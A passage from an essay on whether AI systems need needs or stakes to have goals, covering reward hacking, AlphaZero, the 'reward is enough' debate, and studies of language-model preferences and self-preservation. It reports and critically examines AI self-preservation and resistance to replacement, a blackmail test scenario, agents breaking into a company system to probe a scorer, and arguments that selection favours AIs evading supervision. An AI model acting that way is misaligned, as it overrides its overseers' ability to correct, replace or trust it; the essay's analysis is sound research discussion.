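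Kiefer connects this with reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designer didn't intend. For instance, a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess might switch off its camera. Kiefer grants that people do something similar when they take addictive drugs, but says a person can have reasons to stop, whereas an agent that only maximises reward can't.

One difficulty is that software can contain randomness too. If a program chose its actions using random numbers from a formula, an engineer could replace these with numbers from electrical noise in the hardware. The agent's behaviour would have the same statistical pattern, so performance tests probably wouldn't reveal the difference. Kiefer regards such a replacement as a first step and says that living things have this kind of variability throughout. That is true of brains, but it doesn't explain why the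 physical source of the variation should matter to what an agent can do. His argument is more convincing as a claim about what counts as a motive.

Mortal hardware also doesn't automatically give a system needs. An analogue chip could hold what it has learned in a form that nobody can copy, so that the learning is lost when the chip breaks. But if nothing the chip does affects how long it lasts, it has no need to act.

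Kiefer allows that artificial motivation may be possible. He thinks that computers that use physical noise to represent uncertainty can already achieve the right relation between hardware and computation on a small scale. He also accepts that a machine with real motives might not share human goals, and points out that even plankton are deeply aligned with people by his criterion.

### Is a designed need only another variable?

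A sceptic can say that a need written in by a designer is just another number in a program. Renaming the blood sugar variable "points" in Keramati and Gutkin's simulation would not change how the program runs, so calling it blood sugar does not make the agent hungry.

The usual reply is that genes set our needs too. A rat doesn't choose how much sodium its body requires or how unpleasant a shortage is. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that in real animals, evolution determines the counterparts of their model's set points and exponents. If a need doesn't count when something else put it there, the rat's needs don't count either.

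Kiefer replies that a living creature's motives need not come down to drives fixed by evolution, because animals can change their own set points and lastingly modify even innate fears. A simulated agent can alter many parts of itself, but in his view it can't rationally change its lowest-level code. Animals do differ from many current programs in this way, but the difference may be one of degree. A designer could let an agent's set points change with experience. A fixed rule would govern those changes, but an animal can't change the laws of chemistry that govern its brain either.

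The reply about genes answers the complaint that someone else chose the need. But the sceptic has a better complaint, that the simulated agent's need is only a number. A rat whose brain wrongly registered plenty of sodium would stop looking for salt and could still become ill, whereas setting the agent's deficit to zero removes the deficit itself.

This complaint doesn't apply to a robot with a battery. Changing the reading on its gauge doesn't charge the battery, and deleting a damage report doesn't mend torn skin. An engineer chose the battery, the skin and the sensors, but the robot can still run down or fall apart. Ackley and Littman's creatures are harder to classify. Their deaths have real effects within the simulation, since a dead creature leaves no more offspring, but they have no bodies outside it. Someone who thinks a system has stakes only if it must maintain itself physically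 will say that these creatures have none.

### Whether needs have improved performance

A real need doesn't necessarily make a robot more capable. Suppose two robots run the same program and their gauges show the same falling charge, but one has a hidden power supply that never runs out. They will behave the same way as long as their gauges show the same reading. The best practical argument for a vulnerable body is that it can go wrong in ways its designer never listed, which gives the robot more to learn from. In a similar way, the simulated cells of Egbert and colleagues avoided a poison they had no sensor for, because it slowed their metabolism.

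In 2022, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven reported an experiment that comes closer to a direct comparison. They trained neural networks, some with needs and some without, to classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. In the networks with needs, a network's classifications changed how fast its own artificial neurons learned, so mistakes could interfere with further learning. The researchers kept changing which label went with which kind of picture. The networks with needs adapted better than those without, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

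In this case, a system with a designed need outperformed systems without one, but the result is narrow. The network regulates its learning rate, and any learner does better in a fast-changing world if it learns faster after things change. Engineers can adjust a learning rate without making it depend on the network's own choices. To show that the need itself helped, researchers would have to give a second network the same changes in learning rate at the same moments, but on a schedule that its answers couldn't affect. If the second network did just as well, the benefit would have come from the timing of the changes, not from the need.

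## AlphaZero and skill at a goal set by its designers

Google's AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 as a single program that could learn chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from their rules alone. Its designers chose its goal, which is to win. AlphaZero has no hunger, no battery to recharge and no body that can wear out, and it gains nothing by winning. Its play therefore shows how skilled a system can become with nothing at stake for itself.

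### How AlphaZero learned

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each legal move, a first guess at how promising the move is. The second estimates the expected result of the game, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the player has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of losing, the right estimate is +0.5.

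Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. It has to decide which continuations deserve attention. In programs of this family, as Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, set out, the search next tries the move with the highest value of roughly

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

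where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. It has tried one move 79 times, with an average value of 0.3, and the network gave this move a probability of 0.5. Its score is about 0.36. A second move has an average value of 0.2 and a probability of 0.1, but the search has tried it only 4 times, so its score is 0.4. The search tries the second move next. If that move's average value stays low, its score soon drops below the first move's, and the search returns to the first.

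AlphaZero starts with a random network and plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first term compares the actual result, z, with the network's estimate, v. If the network expected +0.6 and the player lost, this term is 2.56. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the proportions in which the search tried the moves, π. Because the search looks ahead, it usually judges moves better than the network's first guess does. The network learns to guess what the search would have found, and a better network then makes the next search better.

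The network's estimate of the result works much like one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, because AlphaZero uses it to reject a bad move before playing it and losing the game.

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, included a step more like natural selection. After each round of training, the new version played the best earlier version and replaced it only if the new version won 55 per cent of the games. AlphaZero dropped this contest and kept updating one network. It won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. The two programs also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show whether the contest had helped or hindered.

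DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions using features designed by people. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91 per cent of its games against the shogi champion Elmo. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method can be both general and strong.

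### Winning by half a point

In May 2017, DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, by half a point, as DeepMind's *Day 1* (2017) reports. Half a point is the smallest possible margin because the player who moves second gets a bonus, often 7.5 points, that includes a half-point to prevent draws. According to Engadget's *Google's AlphaGo AI defeats the world's best human Go player*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin.

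Suppose a program can play a quiet move that wins 99 per cent of the time, by half a point, or an aggressive move that wins 90 per cent of the time, by 20 points. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the quiet move has an expected value of 0.98 and the aggressive one 0.80. The program therefore plays the quiet move, which makes it look very cautious.

Designers could reward points instead, but Morandin and colleagues explain that the program might then choose a small chance of a huge win over a near-certain small one. For example, a move that wins by 40 points three times in ten and loses by 5 the rest of the time gains 8.5 points on average. A program that maximised average points would choose that move over a safe half-point win and lose seven games in ten.

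A Go player needs a final margin above zero, just as Stephens's bird needs a certain amount of food by dusk, so the same formula applies. In the following example, the final margin follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*.

| Position | Quiet move (s = 5) | Complicated move (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Average margin +5, wins 84% | Average margin +8, wins 66% |
| Behind | Average margin −5, wins 16% | Average margin −8, wins 34% |

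The program should give up three points on average to avoid uncertainty when it is ahead and to add uncertainty when it is behind. Unlike the bird, it has nothing at stake in either case.

Actual programs don't always gamble well. Morandin and colleagues report that programs of this kind play badly in handicap games, and a hobby site, *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 and Go-Playing Programs*, describes the "desperation moves" of older programs that were far behind. Some of these moves may have been sensible gambles, but a program also has trouble distinguishing slightly better moves from slightly worse ones when every move has about a 1 per cent chance of winning. As with the starlings, an apparent attitude to risk may come from the limits of the mechanism.

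Morandin and colleagues built a program called SAI that estimates its chance of winning with any number of bonus points, *x*:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(L + x)))

where L is its expected lead and β is larger when the result is more settled. If L is 5 and β is 0.5, SAI has a 92 per cent chance of winning, and a mistake that costs 2 points lowers this to 82 per cent. If SAI evaluates the same position as though it had to give away 5 points, its chance is 50 per cent and the mistake lowers it to 27 per cent. The mistake now matters much more, so SAI tries harder to keep its lead. Its designers can set how far it adjusts its evaluation in this way. *SAI* (2019) describes a later version that beat a professional-level player on a small board despite a six-point handicap.

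The value of a draw has a similar effect in chess. Under AlphaZero's scoring, a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 55 per cent chance of losing is worth −0.1, so a certain draw, worth 0, is better. If designers used football's system of 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the gamble would be worth 1.35 points and the draw 1. Designers can therefore make a program bolder or more cautious by changing a few numbers, without giving it anything to lose.

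### Definitions that ask only for a goal

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The word "computational" excludes traits such as strength and speed, which help a lion catch prey but don't make it more intelligent. The definition places no condition on where the goals come from.

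Legg and Hutter turned their similar definition into a formula in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test.

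In the formula, reward comes from the environment, and it doesn't matter whether an engineer or natural selection put it there. But AlphaZero's chess network would score very low, because it earns reward in only one kind of environment. Under this definition, a goal set by a designer can be enough for some intelligence, but a high score requires success at a great many goals.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a very intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

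If Bostrom is right, a highly intelligent machine needn't have survival as its final goal. A machine whose final goal was to count grains of sand might still protect itself, because it couldn't count them if it were destroyed. Bostrom thinks many different goals would lead to self-preservation in this way. The machine would maintain itself because it had a goal, which reverses the idea that an organism has goals because it must maintain itself. Bostrom's thesis doesn't refute the view that only living things have goals, since anyone who holds that view would deny that the machine has a final goal.

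### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. They imagined a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To keep the kitchen clean, it would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things go, follow conversations that help it predict future messes, and persuade children to make less mess.

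In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the family. To prevent this, people would have to tell it what not to do, and their intelligence would then partly explain its good behaviour.

A robot that could outwit and kill a family would be intelligent, so the example doesn't show that reward can't produce intelligence. It fits Bostrom's thesis quite well. But it counts against the claim that this particular reward must produce the whole list of abilities. Reward encourages an ability only if there is no easier way to get the reward, and a robot that throws away every dirty plate can get it without understanding conversation.

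Glukhov's other main objection is that a robot can't learn everything it needs by trial and error. AlphaZero could lose any number of games in an exact simulation of chess, but nobody would let a robot break glasses until it learned to handle them, let alone learn by experiment that it mustn't kill. A reward can define the best behaviour without giving a learner any practical way to find it. This is a serious difficulty for the 2021 proposal, though it applies to animals too. Evolution has dealt with part of it by giving animals rewards that don't simply measure fitness and useful biases, such as the rat's readiness to connect nausea with taste, and designers can do the same for robots.

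Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022) also objected that a single number poorly represents conflicting goals, such as cleaning quickly and cleaning quietly. They proposed giving an agent a separate score for each goal. This would change the form of the reward, but people could still choose every score.

### Sutton on goals

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". He argued that without a goal, no action is better or worse than another, so a learner can't check whether what it has learned is right.

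Sutton thinks language models lack a goal in this sense. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next piece of text. Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal, because the predictions don't influence the text that arrives. A chess move, by contrast, changes the position a player faces next. When Patel mentioned models trained to solve math problems, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. But he thinks this is very different from learning how the physical world responds to one's actions.

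Sutton also said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He admires squirrels because they learn by trying things and seeing what happens. When Patel asked what reward a general learning system should have, Sutton answered that "the reward function is arbitrary". It could be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel. He would add a reward for understanding more of one's surroundings. He therefore requires goals and experience, but not ancestors or the danger of dying. He describes AlphaZero's success as gratifying.

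### When a learning system becomes an agent

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that scoring a program's output isn't enough to give it a goal. On Dretske's account, AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, would count as an agent just as the lever-pressing rat does. During training it receives the correct label for each picture, and an internal pattern that occurs for pandas comes to produce the label "panda". But Butlin doesn't think AlexNet is pursuing anything, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next.

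In reinforcement learning, the system receives a score, called a reward, instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect what happens next. It may therefore learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward because that action leads to a situation with more reward later. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and argues that a system that learns to behave in this way is an agent in a minimal sense. Its training then explains both what its parts are for and what the whole system is trying to achieve.

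AlphaZero gets no reward for taking pieces, and it will sacrifice a piece early in a game for an advantage that appears much later. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that learners that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead are capable of something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. AlphaZero seems to qualify, since it uses the rules of the game to work out where its moves could lead.

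Suppose engineers record the move that a reinforcement learner makes in every position and train a second network to copy it. The second network behaves identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training never depended on the results of its moves. He also accepts that Swampman isn't an agent when he first appears. Butlin thinks an agent needs a certain kind of history, which a few hours of training can provide.

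### Borrowed goals

Jaeger holds that an algorithm always acts on someone else's behalf. If that is right, the goal of winning belongs to DeepMind, and AlphaZero only carries it out, as a calculator carries out a sum.

This is true of the final goal, but DeepMind didn't supply the intermediate ones. Nobody told AlphaZero to protect its king or give up a knight for a better position. It learned which situations were worth reaching, and its judgements sometimes differed from those of strong human players. Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because intelligence has to come from learning, which he thought incompatible with being artificial. But AlphaZero is artificial, and it learned how to play. Butlin points out that Dretske's argument is strange, since Dretske had already discussed networks that learn.

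We can test whether the source of a goal affects ability by changing only the source. Suppose an engineer breeds chess networks by deleting the losers and copying the winners with small changes, and by an enormous coincidence ends up with exactly AlphaZero's network. With the same search, it will play exactly as well as AlphaZero, just as Swampman would match Davidson in ability.

Changing the goal itself does affect ability. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts. They then trained it further on games against itself, with the goal of winning rather than predicting accurately. People chose both goals, so the change affected ability because of what the goals were, not who chose them.

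Butlin's copying network supports the same conclusion. It wins as many games as the original, even though in his view it has no goal. If the rules changed, a system that was still learning from its results could adapt, while the copy would need a new expert to imitate. But this difference depends on how each system learns now, and an engineer could let the copy learn from its results too.

The source of a goal can still make an indirect difference, because it affects what else a system has to learn. DeepMind gave AlphaZero a complete list of legal moves, an exact simulation and a result for every finished game. AlphaZero never has to find out what counts as winning, or whether a noise in the next room matters more than the game. Animals constantly have to answer such questions, which takes a good deal of intelligence. Lee's complaint that people choose the problems for AI has some merit,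 because choosing and defining a problem can be harder than solving it. AlphaZero's victories don't settle whether a system without needs could choose and define problems for itself.

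## What language models can do and what they appear to want

AlphaZero learned only board games, but language models learn from text about almost everything, and people use them for tasks their designers never listed. Neither kind of system has to feed or repair itself. The people who wrote the text did, though, and language models sometimes behave as though they too prefer, avoid or fear things.

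### Prediction, ratings, rewards and customers

A model's training begins with prediction. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is usually a word or part of one. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty

−ln p

where p is the probability it gave the piece that actually came next. If p was 0.2, the penalty is 1.6, and if p was 0.5, it is 0.7. To keep the penalty low across a huge range of writing, the model has to pick up grammar, facts, styles and a good deal about how people behave. Sutton denies that this gives it a goal, but it strongly affects what the model becomes good at.

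Later training adds other pressures. People rate the model's answers, and training favours the kinds they like, as in the method that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss. Training rewards the model for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Companies also try out different versions on their customers, keep the ones that people use more, and retire models that fall behind.

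In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shape language models with those that shaped animals. Natural selection gave animals a drive to keep their bodies in balance and stay alive, along with fear, anger, disgust and a desire for status. In his account, text prediction instead produces an imitator that can continue almost any kind of writing. Rewards for tasks add an urge to guess what the task is and how to score well on it, and selection by users adds a craving for approval. He calls this process "commercial evolution".

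Karpathy also thinks that selection made animals' abilities more even, because an animal faces many tasks at once and failing at any of them can kill it. A model faces no such threat when it miscounts the letters in a word. Models' abilities can be uneven. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), models searched for food in a simulated world. They collected two to three times as much when the program listed the positions of nearby objects as when it drew the same surroundings as a map made of keyboard characters.

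But the threat of death doesn't make animals good at everything. Garcia's rats readily learned only the associations that selection had probably favoured, and a model's strengths may similarly depend on what its training covered. If so, more varied training would make its abilities more even without putting it in any danger.

The engineer Eric Drexler describes another difference in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, 2026). An animal that dies young only removes its genes from the population. When a model makes a bad prediction, training uses the error to calculate how to change the model's internal numbers, so even a useless early version helps to produce a better one. The calculation depends on how well the model performs, but not on whether it continues to exist.

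### Performance by late 2026

Models trained in this way now do well at tasks that most people would say require intelligence. OpenAI (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports testing the same model on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. It scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model. The best score in March had been 0.5 per cent.

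For longer tasks, the research organisation METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

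Models do less well when nobody can specify in advance what a good result would be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This record is evidence against any version of the functional claim that says a system without stakes would fail at mathematics, new puzzles or day-long programming tasks. Supporters of the claim could more plausibly cite models' weakness in open-ended research, because an animal's needs help it decide which problems matter. But open-ended research is also hard to score automatically, so models get less useful practice at it. The two explanations suggest different remedies, and better scoring would be much easier to try than giving a model needs.

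### Choosing between five hundred outcomes

To find out whether models have consistent preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the model's choices as closely as possible:

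P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Stephens's model of the hungry bird. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.125, the model should pick the first 84 per cent of the time.

If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, a single scale of values can't account for their preferences. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets. They also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

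Some of the preferences sound like an animal's. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Many models moderately favoured outcomes in which AI systems like themselves multiplied, and larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values.

But the models' choices had no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences became more similar as the models got larger, and suggest that this is because they learned from much of the same text. A system that had learned how people usually rank things could rank them very consistently without caring about any of them.

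Later work raises doubts about how stable the preferences are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how 30 models choose between sooner and later rewards. It reports that some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the surrounding scenario changed, while others' barely changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues more generally that a model's preferences depend on the context in which people use it.

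### Choosing work and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between doing a set number of small jobs and doing twice as many of the same kind. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative work required answers of the same length, models usually chose the smaller number of jobs more often for the tedious work. This difference was larger in more capable models.

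In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora and wrote 20 more to match what models produce when free to write anything. Almost every model preferred these 20 to every other kind of question. Given a choice between the most and least popular kinds, a model would typically pick the favourite 97 per cent of the time. Models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear.

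These are preferences in the ordinary behavioural sense because they are consistent enough to predict what a model will do. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of them, because training often rewards models for doing tedious work. But models may prefer the "leisure" questions simply because the researchers built them from the models' own free writing. Whatever makes a model likely to write about a subject could also make it likely to choose a question about it. People also complain about tedious work far more than they praise it, and a model could learn this pattern from text even though sorting 160 words doesn't tire it.

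Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found that preferences were much less coherent when the choices concerned the models themselves. They tested whether eight models would sacrifice other goals to avoid threats such as shutdown, deletion or closer oversight, or to gain rewards such as free time. Of 48 combinations of a model and a type of threat or reward, only 5 showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A strong general aversion to being switched off should have appeared in these tests.

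### Pain that exists only in the prompt

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted a test that biologists use on animals. An animal that accepts mild cold to get good food, but not severe cold, is weighing the food against the cold. In the adapted test, a language model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the goal of getting as many as possible. In one condition, the prompt said that picking 3 would also cause momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. In another, it said that picking 2 would also bring pleasure. The researchers ran each version of the prompt 50 times on nine models.

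Every model picked 3 every time when no pain or pleasure was involved. Once either was added, four models made at least one clear trade-off, taking the points when the pain or pleasure was weak and giving them up when it was strong. For GPT-4o, each step up the numerical pain scale multiplied the odds of picking 3 by about 0.2. For example, if it picked 3 in 80 per cent of runs at one level, it would pick 3 in about 44 per cent at the next.

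The other results suggest that the models were responding to the wording and to their safety training. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the slightest pain, which Keeling and colleagues attribute to safety measures that discourage harmful suggestions. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain. It would be very odd for an animal to avoid moderate shocks and accept the worst one, but a model might not have learned that "excruciating" pain is worse than "extremely intense" pain.

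Keeling and colleagues don't claim that the models felt anything. A model may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use that knowledge in the game without pain motivating the model. Elliot's case shows that someone can know what matters to people while lacking the signals that normally guide them, though he once had those signals.

### Attitudes to gambling

Models also tend to avoid variable outcomes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model they tested, though to very different degrees. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' findings about gambles. They report that a model's value for *N* units of something, such as human lives, often rises with the logarithm of *N*. Each extra unit then adds less value than the one before, so the model would prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average, as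 Keramati and Gutkin's agent does.

A test like the one that put juncos in a cold room would keep the gamble the same and change how much the model needed to win. Even if the model then switched between the safe option and the gamble, it might only be following Stephens's formula, as a game program can with nothing at stake. People also write a lot of cautious financial advice, and a model could learn its usual caution from that.

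### Attacks in a simulated famine

Masumori and Ikegami's simulation gave models something closer to a need. Each agent lost 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed still, and it died if its energy ran out. The instructions listed these rules and the available actions, which included sharing energy and killing other agents to take theirs, but did not tell the agents to survive.

In the extreme test, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They also ran a version with one sentence added to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

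| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, "game" instructions | Shared, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five under the standard instructions and in one under the "game" instructions. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time, so the headline figures are much weaker evidence than they appear.

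GPT-4o attacked less in the "game". Masumori and Ikegami suggest this is because its ordinary attacks reflected a real survival instinct, but the drop is at least as plausibly evidence that they didn't. A hungry animal needs food whatever the situation is called, and the agents' energy ran down in the same way under both sets of instructions. The prompts also included the number of steps each agent had survived, a list of its descendants, and a request for its "thoughts and feelings", all of which encourage a model to write a story about staying alive.

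In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. These three advanced only about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on a safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that turned back gave up little chance of success, and its refusal doesn't show that it valued its life above its task.

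The eight models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.2, with far more trials. Each model had to decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each of the 1,000 scenarios had two versions with the same scores. The model played the system already in use in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The researchers counted a model as biased if it recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but installing the new one when it played the replacement.

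GPT-5.2-Chat did this in 61.3 per cent of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5 per cent. More than half of the models did it in over 40 per cent. Biased models often invented switching costs when they played the old system and dismissed the same costs when they played the new one. The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were close.

### Imitation, task or drive

A model that resists replacement might be imitating people, who usually don't want to die or lose their jobs. It might be protecting its task, as Bostrom expects machines to do for a wide range of possible goals. Or training might have given it a drive to keep running regardless of its task.

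These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model is imitating, its resistance to shutdown should vary with the story in the prompt. If it is protecting its task, it should stop resisting once the task is finished, or when shutting down would help to complete it. If it has an independent drive to keep running, its resistance should persist when both the story and the task change, and it should sometimes sacrifice success at its tasks to avoid shutdown.

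Imitation is the explanation that best fits most of the experiments. One sentence about a game may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the survival behaviour to human writing. Migliarini and colleagues' result looks like a model taking whichever side the prompt assigns, since a system not yet installed has no role to preserve. Giving one model more time to reason reduced its bias from 69.8 to 37.9 per cent. If the bias had come from the model working out that it must survive to achieve its goals, more reasoning should have helped it reach that conclusion.

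In an essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains a well-known blackmail test in the same way. Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, found that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. Boudry points out that nearly every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail, so a model good at continuing stories would naturally produce it. He thinks an agent with access to someone's email can still do real damage while playing a role.

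There is also some support for the view that this behaviour comes from the tasks models are given. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that a capable system that knows enough about its situation can seem to protect itself as a side effect of pursuing a goal. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Other evidence is ambiguous. Migliarini and colleagues note that critics of one report that models resisted shutdown thought conflicting instructions might have caused the resistance.

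Researchers have not yet shown that any model has a survival drive like an animal's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies and concludes that they can't distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler responses to dramatic scenarios. Neither study tested for less obvious signs, such as a model gathering resources or hiding its abilities long before any threat appeared.

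Models could still develop a drive to avoid shutdown. Training on very long tasks might reward agents for avoiding interruptions, and they could then do so even when it doesn't help with a task. A model that resisted shutdown in every setting would have such a drive even if it had first learned the behaviour from novels, because, as with Swampman, the origin of a disposition doesn't change what it does now.

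### Wolves, dogs and language models

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to produce selfish AI systems even if nobody wants them. He argues that Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection hold, because AI systems vary, companies copy the successful ones, and the others fall out of use. Competition also pushes companies to give their systems more freedom and less supervision. An agent whose only rule is not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to perform better and spread. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off will also tend to spread. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI systems could pass in minutes, so the process would be far faster than biological evolution.

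In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Wolves that look after themselves leave more offspring, but breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people and bred from obedient ones. At present, people likewise decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. Companies also borrow each other's ideas and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection mostly accumulates small changes within separate lineages.

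Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and could build AI weapons. They also think market competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and its designers don't fully understand how it works, but they point out that breeders shaped animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

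A selfish system could also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a good reply to an argument based on selection alone, but the first traces of selfishness could come from human text. Drexler describes how models could learn survival-minded behaviour from the people they imitate. This behaviour could then persist if the people selecting the models failed to notice it, even if selection had not created it.

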